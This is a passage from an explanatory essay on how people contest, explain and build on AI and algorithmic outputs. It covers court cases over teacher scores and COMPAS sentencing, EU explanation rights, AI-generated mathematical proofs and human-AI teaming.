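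The district objected that the Constitution doesn't entitle anyone to reproduce a score to the last decimal place. But the ratings had sharp cut-offs, so teachers who scored −2.01 and −1.99 received different ratings. SAS's right to keep its secrets didn't help the district either. Smith wrote that if a public agency bases such decisions on secret algorithms that rule out due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy without making the company reveal its secrets.

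The teachers' challenge to the rule itself failed. They argued that the scores were volatile and biased against some kinds of classes, but such a policy only has to be a rational means to a legitimate end, and Smith held that even a blunt tool can meet that standard. He let the case continue only on whether teachers could check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. The case never reached trial, and Education Week (2017) reported a settlement that October. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended the dismissal of Houston teachers over these scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

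### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed the use of a secret score in sentencing in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten, and he scored high on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

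Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighed its factors. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The Supreme Court replied that he could check the inputs. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times the police had arrested him, which was given as 12. He could also argue that other evidence contradicted the scores, and he had seen everything the judge had seen.

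In terms of the four attacks, Loomis could contest the data but not the calculation or most of the rule. This mattered in the dispute over gender. Loomis said that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. Because the method was secret, neither side could prove its account, and the court approved the use of gender without establishing how the program used it. A defence expert testified that the trial court didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

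The Wisconsin Supreme Court did limit how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, that some studies raise concerns about minority offenders, and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

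The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Houston treated a low score as a reason for dismissal, while Loomis's trial judge said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. But a lot then depends on how much weight the judge actually gave the score, which a defendant can't observe. The written warnings help only a little, because a judge learns from them that such scores can be wrong, but not whether this one is, and people who review an AI's advice often accept its mistakes.

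### A right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

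*How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the credit agency's client "draws strongly" on it. The ruling closed a loophole, since an agency could otherwise have said that it only calculated the score and that its client made the decision.

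Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because the word appears only in the preamble. The Court of Justice settled this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

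A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need. He listed the data about her, the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. He also included the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the other information was true.

The Court of Justice confirmed that CK had a genuine right to an explanation, because people can't effectively contest a decision whose reasons they don't understand. However complex the system is, the company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to the process that produced the decision.

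This is almost the reverse of the Houston ruling, where teachers had plain descriptions and the judge found they needed the means to recalculate their scores. Each kind of information helps a person challenge a different kind of error. A short account of which facts were used would help CK notice that the company had the wrong address for her, but she would need the formula to show that it had added up her points wrongly.

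The Court of Justice's ruling on trade secrets partly combines the two. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A judge or regulator may therefore see the formula even if CK never does. Austria had a law that normally refused access if a trade secret was involved, and the court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

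Article 22 still covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may avoid it by having an employee take a real part in the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act reaches further, covering decisions that an organization bases on output from a high-risk AI system in areas such as credit, hiring and public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

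Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not change the date for Article 86, but it would delay the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, so it is uncertain how much people could use the right before those provisions apply.

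### What to change, and whether the rule is right

The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed for such cases in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without making companies reveal how their systems work.

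The woman with 48 points needs 12 more. Any of these changes would have been enough by itself:

- an income of €36,000 instead of €30,000
- six years in her job instead of three
- no missed payment
- a different postcode

A program has to choose which to report. Wachter and colleagues look for an alternative set of facts, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real facts, f(x′) is the system's output for the alternative facts, and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term penalizes alternatives that miss the wanted output, and a larger λ increases that penalty. The second term, d, measures how far the alternative is from the person's real situation. To compare euros with years, d divides each change by how much people typically differ on that factor. If incomes typically differ from the median by €10,000 and time in a job by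 two years, the pay rise counts as 6,000/10,000 = 0.6 and the extra years as 3/2 = 1.5, so of these two the program would report the pay rise.

The bank then writes that she would have received the loan with an income of €36,000. This is true, and it gives her a target, provided the bank hasn't changed its rule by the time she reaches it. But she doesn't learn that the bank has a missed payment on file, so if the record is wrong, she won't know to have it corrected. She doesn't learn about the postcode either. All four statements are equally faithful to the program, and the bank's choice among them largely determines what she can contest.

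Even with all four, she could not tell whether the rule is right. She would know that the bank refused her the loan because of her postcode, which is a good reason to ask questions, but not whether people who live there default more often or whether the bank may lawfully consider postcodes. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to judge whether a system is fair.

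### Why a court can't cross-examine a machine

A human witness testifies under oath, and the other side can ask what she saw, how good the light was and whether she has a reason to lie. Courts generally exclude hearsay, or second-hand statements, partly because nobody can question the original speaker in this way. Nor can anyone question a program that compares DNA samples or put it under oath. People can question a language model, but its explanation of an earlier output may not match what produced that output.

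In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth proposed ways to expose faults in machine evidence, as cross-examination can for human sources. A designer can build in a falsehood, an output can be ambiguous, and an analysis can rest on a bad assumption. In one New York murder case, two programs analysed the same DNA mixture and gave conflicting results about whether it implicated the defendant. Under Roth's proposals, the opposing side could inspect the software before trial, run it with different inputs and assumptions, and see its earlier outputs, much as defendants can obtain a witness's earlier statements. Judges could require proof of reliability, and the people who designed or operated the machine could testify.

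An appeals court in New Jersey ordered something close to the first of these in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample. Its maker would let the defence inspect the source code only under strict conditions, and the company's founder estimated that one person would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines. The court held that the defence was entitled to the code under a confidentiality order, partly because outsiders had found faults in similar programs.

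Source code is most useful when people wrote the rules that the program follows. The code that runs a neural network reveals little about why the network matched two faces. For such systems, Roth's proposal to let the other side run the program on its own inputs would probably expose more errors than reading the code.

### Rule 707

American federal courts require expert witnesses to show that their methods, including any AI they use, are reliable, but this requirement doesn't cover other witnesses. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

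Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would have applied the standard for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The judiciary's rule-makers published it for comment in August 2025, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Some critics thought the rule was premature, and most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Some feared that the rule would encourage parties to use AI evidence without an expert, but she replied that "the status quo already allows this".

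In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) rewrote the draft. A party would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. According to the committee's note, if nobody can explain a system's results, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and validation studies show a low error rate.

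So a justification could replace a process explanation. That is reasonable for deciding whether a jury may hear the evidence, but a low error rate doesn't help a defendant show that the system got his own case wrong. The note recognizes that AI output may be harder to attack than an expert's testimony, and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

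Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May not to move it forward without first consulting technical experts. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by the advocacy group LCJ, describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

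Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, making them inadmissible unless they fit an exception, as with second-hand statements by people. The committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI. Bellin replies that the hearsay rules already include a well-developed system for deciding which out-of-court statements a jury should hear.

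### Explaining a decision and justifying it

The bank could give the woman a complete and faithful explanation of her 48 points without justifying the postcode deduction. To justify it, the bank has to give reasons, such as evidence that customers in those postcodes default more often than others with the same income and record, and an argument that the law allows it to use this fact. The bank holds the data on defaults, so it makes more sense to ask the bank to justify the rule than to ask her to refute it.

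Courts already expect human judges to explain their decisions. In Wisconsin, a judge who imposes a sentence without explaining the reasoning commits an error, and since *Loomis* the reasons must support the sentence without relying on a risk score.

However, someone can write a justification afterwards for a decision that a score determined. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. He argued that good reasons for a sentence don't make up for using a bad one. The Supreme Court disagreed, but the argument has some force, since a judge who has seen a high score may find the other reasons for prison more convincing than he otherwise would. People therefore need to be told what part the AI played, as Article 86 requires, even when the decision comes with good reasons.

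There is little direct evidence on whether better explanations lead to more successful appeals. Some figures on American health insurance are suggestive, but they don't separate AI decisions from human ones. In 2018 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported on Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. From 2014 to 2016, patients and providers appealed only 1 per cent of refusals, and insurers reversed 75 per cent of the refusals they were asked to reconsider. In 2015, government auditors also cited 45 per cent of the contracts they examined for denial letters with incomplete or incorrect information.

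The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than most, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of all refusals were wrong. They do suggest that many people with a good case never appeal. Some of them might appeal if the letter were clearer, but others will lack the time or money, or be too ill. CK's case concerned a phone contract for €10 a month. She had a lawyer and a final judgment in her favour from October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

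## What does it take to build new work on an AI result?

Researchers who build on an AI result usually accept that it is right, whereas someone who contests a decision is looking for a mistake. The researchers want to know what else follows from the result, whether the method works on other problems and what to try next. Mathematics is a good place to study this because a computer can settle whether a result is right, leaving only those other questions open.

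### What remains after a proof passes

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides problem solving into five stages. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, and someone then explains it so that other mathematicians can follow it. The community accepts it, mainly through referees and journals. Finally, the result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable.

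Until recently, the stages tended to happen together. A person who solved a hard problem had usually developed a technique along the way and could teach it to students and colleagues. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of overall progress. An AI system can now produce a verified proof without the other stages. If the work stops there, mathematicians know one more fact, but nobody can adapt the method to a related problem or teach it.

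Tao also expects a backlog, because proofs will arrive faster than people can write up and referee them. By August 2026, a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems already held dozens of AI-generated submissions. In many cases no expert had vouched for the proof, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to do so themselves.

Clearer writing would help, but Tao thinks a text can be too polished. Authors who struggled with a step tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show the reader where to slow down. A text that presents hard and routine steps equally smoothly is hard to learn from, even though it is easy to read. Tao illustrates this with a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he annotated in frustration when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. Tao is one very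 gifted reader, though, and others may have given up. A good writer can also mark the hard steps on purpose in a polished text.

Tao proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof as incomplete until a human can explain it, even if it has passed a formal check.

### Why the Jacobian counterexample exists

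Nothing in the arithmetic that refuted the Jacobian conjecture showed why 1,329 coefficients should cancel. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that current AI models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why".

When Tao worked through the example, he found most of the "why" in polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a linear polynomial, as + bt, by a quadratic one, cs² + dst + et², gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic.

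However, two pairs that are close together never give the same cubic, provided the linear polynomial isn't also a factor of the quadratic. Changing a pair slightly moves its factors slightly, so someone who sees only the new cubic can still tell which factor was the linear polynomial. Tao rules out shared factors by requiring a²e − abd + b²c = 1. The requirement also fixes the scale, since otherwise one could double the linear polynomial, halve the quadratic and get the same product.

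Multiplication is then reversible near any given pair but not overall, as a counterexample requires. Local reversibility also explains the cancellation. The determinant is zero only where a polynomial map isn't locally reversible, so for this map it is never zero. Over the complex numbers, every non-constant polynomial is zero somewhere, so the determinant must be constant and its other 1,329 coefficients must be zero.

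The conjecture is about maps between spaces of the same dimension, so Tao still had to trim the example. A pair has five coefficients, and the condition above leaves four of them free. He then fixes the cubic's s²t coefficient at 1, which leaves three dimensions on each side. Translated into his coordinates, the three colliding points are the three ways of splitting the cubic t(s − t/2)(s + t/2):

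- (0, 0, −1/4) stands for t times (s² − t²/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2) stands for (s − t/2) times (st + t²/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2) stands for (−s − t/2) times (−st + t²/2)

Tao's account makes the example less mysterious, but one surprise remains. For the example to count, three freely chosen numbers must be enough to label every allowed pair, using only polynomials. This works for only one of the three basic ways of cutting the space down to three dimensions, and it depends on two equations having a single common solution when there could have been six. Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

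### What other people did with it

Some uses of the counterexample needed no explanation. Anyone can extend it to four or more dimensions by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. *One Tiny Map*, a newsletter article by Aragon, lists other conjectures it also refuted, including the Dixmier conjecture in three or more dimensions, which concerns the algebra of differential operators. Mathematicians had already proved that the Dixmier conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, so the counterexample refuted both.

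Alpöge announced the map on 19 July 2026, and the next day Gallagher published an infinite family of such maps, in which three, four or any larger number of points land on the same point. Tao's post came a day after that, so his digestion cannot have made these examples possible.

Later work did rely on an explanation, but a different one. On 23 July David Speyer described the example using the tangent lines of a curve. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it, so a map that takes a point on the parabola and a distance along its tangent, and returns the point reached, sends two different inputs to the same output. For the curve behind Alpöge's example, usually three inputs share an output. The map fails to be locally reversible only on the curve itself, where tangent lines merge, and a change of coordinates moves those points to infinity.

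*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) replaces Speyer's plane curves with surfaces in higher dimensions. The paper gives five explicit maps, including one in five dimensions that typically sends 12 points to the same place. It also proves that this map and several others are not rewritten versions of the earlier examples with extra coordinates added. Gao credits Claude Fable 5 with help on the proofs and the writing but not with the main idea. Someone who knew only that the first map had passed its check would have had little idea what to generalize.

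By September, mathematicians could find such a map without an AI system. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026), who had written a well-known book on the conjecture 26 years earlier, described a method for doing so.

### The debt and who pays it

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the future work that hasty code creates. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Cohn (2026) applies the term to AI proofs. Cohn argues that answers are much less useful without understanding, partly because people who don't understand a subject rarely ask for the answer that would help them most.

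Cohn contrasts two cases from human mathematics. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving a problem that Cohn had worked on for years, and her solution opened up several lines of research that he could join. Shinichi Mochizuki has published what he says is a proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Cohn writes that even if the proof is valid, other mathematicians have not fully understood it, so it has had little of the influence one would hope for.

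Cohn finds that current AI models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions. Their proofs are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation, and going through one carefully can be very unpleasant. Human proofs often start out in the same state, but their authors try to tidy them up. With an AI proof, someone else may have to do the tidying, and they will get less credit than the person who announced the result.

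The comparison with Mochizuki's papers doesn't quite fit AI proofs that have passed Lean. Mathematicians who can't follow his papers don't know whether the conjecture is true, so they can't safely use even the result.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further than Cohn, arguing that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. A proof lets someone believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, because in principle they can go through the argument themselves. It also passes on the ideas that made the theorem provable, which mathematicians can then use in other work. A formal proof can do its job "without recourse to intelligibility", and they conclude that the recent AI proofs don't meet their standard.

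Part of this is a dispute about what to call a proof, which gives no reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis. Their stronger point is that mathematicians used to get certainty and ideas from the same document and can now get one without the other. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis suggests why the ideas may matter more to the next researcher. He says a theorem in one of his own papers was straightforward to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express.

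### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

Even so, a theorem that nobody understands can be useful at once. For decades mathematicians have published results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if it is, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x · ln x / (8π), for every x from 2,657 upwards. There are about 18 sextillion primes below 10²⁴, and the estimate is off by less than about 2.2 trillion. The hypothesis has been known to be true since November 2026, so anyone can now use Schoenfeld's bound without reading the Lean code.

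In his announcement, Alpöge says he expects the argument to prove a still more general version of the hypothesis, given more time. Anyone who tries to extend it has to know which steps still work in the more general setting and which need replacing, and they can't learn that from the fact that the original argument passed a check.

Understanding can also come after the proof. In the summer of 2026, an internal version of Claude proved that more than 67.25 per cent of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line where Riemann conjectured they all lie, and are "simple", meaning that the function's derivative is not also zero there. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than $2/3$ of the zeros*, calls that proof technically intricate and says that its main mechanism is not immediately transparent. Lamzouri replaced its whole framework of matrices with a single inequality, and could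 then directly apply a known theorem by Hugh Montgomery about the spacing of the zeros. The new proof is shorter and conceptually simpler, and it appeared very soon after the original.

One guest on Science Friday expected that when an AI finds a proof people have difficulty understanding, they will often try to prove the theorem themselves and may discover a new proof. Knowing that the theorem is true must make the search easier, because nobody has to look for counterexamples. But the work requires someone with the right expertise and enough time. If AI systems produce hundreds of results a month, nobody may ever do this work for most of them.

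### Explaining the Riemann proof

Alpöge wrote on 20 November that he expected others to simplify his proof massively, "likely immediately", and that he would do his best to understand and explain it. A few days later, Kevin Buzzard told The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

People have made progress on the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into fourteen components and three steps:

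- The proof establishes a limit on how far certain sums over the primes can rise above their expected values. The limit holds throughout certain long ranges of numbers, and there are such ranges as far out as one likes.
- A zero to the right of Riemann's line would make those sums swing further than the limit allows, so there are no zeros on that side.
- The non-trivial zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left either, and all of them must lie on the line.

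Specialists already understood the last two steps well. The hard part is proving the limit, which uses long chains of theta lifts, operations that each turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge writes that for a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. He thought this one line would astonish his colleagues.

The accounts written so far can teach a mathematician why the limit on the sums would prove the hypothesis, but not why the limit holds. Rubinstein's guide works through the simplest case in full but does not prove the main inequality. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offers a short derivation that builds on Rubinstein's guide and the shortened Lean proof but, according to its abstract, does not derive the key arithmetic bound.

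Many mathematicians are interested in understanding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it. The proof was then eleven days old, so it is far too early to conclude that people will never understand it.

### Can AI systems do the explaining?

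If AI systems get better at writing, they might supply the missing explanations themselves. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, argues that an obscure proof may have clearer versions that prove the same result, and that a computer could look for them. He suggests judging a proof's clarity partly by its length when it can use a shared library of definitions and known theorems. A program would shorten the proof by replacing repeated passages with a single definition, much as a programmer moves repeated code into a function.

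Something like this has already happened to the Riemann proof, which Sernau and his colleagues cut to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's page also lists a "readable edition" of the shortened proof, which is four times as long, at about 300,000 lines. This suggests that length is a poor guide to clarity once the obvious repetition has been removed. Letovsky himself allows that there may be other criteria.

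Some evidence also suggests that AI systems can already write acceptable proofs in ordinary prose. Tao describes First Proof, a project that gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems in 2026 and had experts referee the solutions for correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that the referees thought essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Tao still finds that AI-written mathematics often explains trivial points at length and the new idea too briefly, though he expects considerable improvement.

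Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports using AI to understand mathematical ideas better. This fits Cohn's view that nobody gains a deep understanding passively, however good the book or teacher, because asking an AI system questions and working out the answers takes more engagement than only reading a fluent summary. If AI systems do learn to explain, De Toffoli and Duede's objection would be much weaker, because it concerns proofs that people can't understand, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

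### Opaque predictions that scientists can test

Scientists outside mathematics have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, but they can often test an AI's suggestion by experiment. Eamon Duede bases his argument in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) on this, distinguishing between using a neural network to find a hypothesis and using it as the evidence that the hypothesis is true. He argues that opacity is a problem when the network is the evidence, but does no harm when the network only supplies the hypothesis, because researchers then confirm the hypothesis by methods that don't depend on the network.

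In *Advancing Mathematics by Guiding Human Intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometric measurements. The predictions were so accurate that there had to be a connection between the two, which nobody had known about. The mathematicians formulated a conjecture, found that it was false, corrected it and proved the corrected version. The theorem rests on their proof, so it doesn't matter that nobody can interpret the network's weights.

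Duede is right about the theorem's status, but the same case shows how an explanation can help people find a theorem. The researchers measured which inputs most influenced the network's predictions. Three inputs stood out, and the mathematicians built their conjecture around them. Without this analysis of feature importance, they would have known that a connection existed but had much less idea where to look for it.

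His 2023 argument is consistent with his later article on the Riemann proof, though the two might seem to conflict. Lean confirmed the proof independently of Claude, so by the 2023 argument Claude's opacity doesn't undermine anyone's knowledge that the hypothesis is true. In the later article, he complains that people can't read the proof itself.

Research on antibiotics shows the same difference between confirming a result and building on it. Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a Structural Class of Antibiotics with Explainable Deep Learning*, tested whether 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether they harmed human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising ones, a search algorithm then looked for a part of the molecule that scored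 highly by itself.

The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked against the bacterium were concentrated in groups that shared one of these parts. One group also reduced infections in mice with MRSA, a strain that resists many common antibiotics.

A chemist who only wants to know whether a compound kills bacteria can test it and ignore the explanation. But a list of successful compounds doesn't show which features of a molecule to keep while changing the rest to make it safer or more potent. The explanation gives chemists a place to start by identifying a part that the compounds share. The laboratory experiments also tested the explanation, because if that part had nothing to do with the effect, compounds containing it should have done no better than others. These experiments could not show how the compounds kill bacteria, which took separate experiments.

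### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People can sometimes learn from a system that produces no reasons. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Sokol and Flach thought most of the skill of its predecessor, AlphaGo, was inaccessible to people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of AlphaZero's knowledge and teach it to four grandmasters.

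The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept only the concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and could be taught. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other positions.

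The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts. They then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, without any explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Player | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The first three had 12 puzzles in each round and the fourth had 16, so the fourth player's gain was one more right answer. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. It also didn't test whether the players won more games afterwards.

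Still, the result is evidence that people can learn at least some of this knowledge. Making it accessible took a lot of work, since the researchers had to discard most of the patterns they found and choose good examples of the rest. The pupils were also among the best players in the world and could work out for themselves what a move was for, which a beginner could not.

### Maintaining code that nobody wrote

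Programmers build on AI output every day. To add a feature to a program, they have to understand the existing code well enough to avoid breaking it. Passing tests don't ensure this, because the tests cover what the program already does.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next person to change. Nearly all of the 151 participants were professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned other developers to extend one kind of code or the other without AI help. Those who extended AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the rest in how long they took or in the quality of what they wrote.

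So AI-assisted code was not noticeably harder to work on, at least in a small application. But the first group of developers had chosen what to accept from the assistant and fitted it into the program themselves. That is quite different from a large system that AI agents wrote and no person has read, where nobody could tell a newcomer why a piece of code is there.

Using an AI assistant may affect how much a person learns. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete tasks using a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The developers with the assistant did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

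Developers who handed the whole task to the assistant tended to do badly in the quiz, while those who asked it about the concepts, or asked it to explain the code it had written, did much better. The developers chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place. Even so, this result is more hopeful for explanations than most of the experiments on catching an AI's mistakes, perhaps because these developers asked for the explanations and then had to use what they had learned.

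Another AI system can now do much of the maintenance, so a programmer may not need to understand every function, just as a number theorist can use the Riemann hypothesis without reading 17 million lines of proof. But somebody still has to decide what the program should do next and recognize when a change has broken something that no test covers. To do that, they need to know what each part of the program is for and which parts depend on one another.

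## What must a person know about an AI to work with it?

A good explanation of one output is of limited use to someone who will keep working with the same AI. A programmer who has an AI agent change one part of a program today will probably have it change another part tomorrow, and a doctor will use the same diagnostic system for many more patients. Both have to decide which work to hand over, predict what the system will do with it, and notice when it has misinterpreted an instruction.

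Researchers use the phrase "human-AI team" for very different arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 papers into five kinds of team. In one study, a person and an AI check faces at the door of a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI fly a reconnaissance mission. The person at the door can judge each face separately, much like participants in the experiments on single decisions, but the crew have to keep adjusting to one another. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over easily from one kind of team to another.

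### Common ground

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for working together. The partners must agree, usually without saying so, to pursue a shared aim and to give notice if they drop out. Each must be able to predict roughly what the other will do. Each must also be able to redirect the other when conditions change. Finally, they must maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and know they share.

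Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check. Both of them had access to the information before the call, but the commander didn't know that they shared it until afterwards.

Automation can erode common ground without anyone noticing. If ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft, the automatic controls can compensate, and the pilots may not learn of the problem until the controls are close to their limit. The pilots then take over late and unprepared. In the air, a sign that the controls were correcting harder and harder would help them more than an explanation of how the controls work. Such a sign is hard to design because an alarm with a fixed threshold usually goes off too early or too late.

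Klein and colleagues also point out that making a system more adaptable can make it less predictable. Suppose the diagnostic system learns which tests the doctor tends to decline and stops suggesting them. When it leaves out a test, she no longer knows whether the patient doesn't need it or the system has adapted to her habits.

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) name two basic needs. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. A person could do both without learning why the machine produced a particular output.

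*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, makes a similar distinction between "display transparency", which shows what the AI is doing as it does it, and "explainability", which gives the reasons for something it has already done or recommended. In fast work, the committee expects people to rely mainly on the display and to use explanations afterwards, to improve their understanding of the system for next time. An AI teammate should show its goals, plans, progress, confidence and limits, and perhaps its past reliability. All this is more necessary when a system keeps learning, because what people learned about it in their own training goes out of date.

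The report cites some evidence that such information helps. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people had to decide when to use an AI agent's recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct acceptances by 11 per cent and correct rejections by 12 per cent. Adding its uncertainty raised correct rejections by another 14 per cent but correct acceptances by only 2 per cent. However, studies of transparency differ widely in what they display, and some researchers think people under pressure will have no attention to spare for the extra information.

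### The smallest correction that makes a plan make sense

Sometimes an AI's plan looks wrong only because the person is missing a fact. Suppose a rescue robot is working in a damaged building while its commander watches from outside with the old floor plan. On her map, the quickest way to a trapped man is a corridor that takes four minutes. The robot instead proposes a seven-minute route through the loading bay that, according to her map, goes through a locked door.

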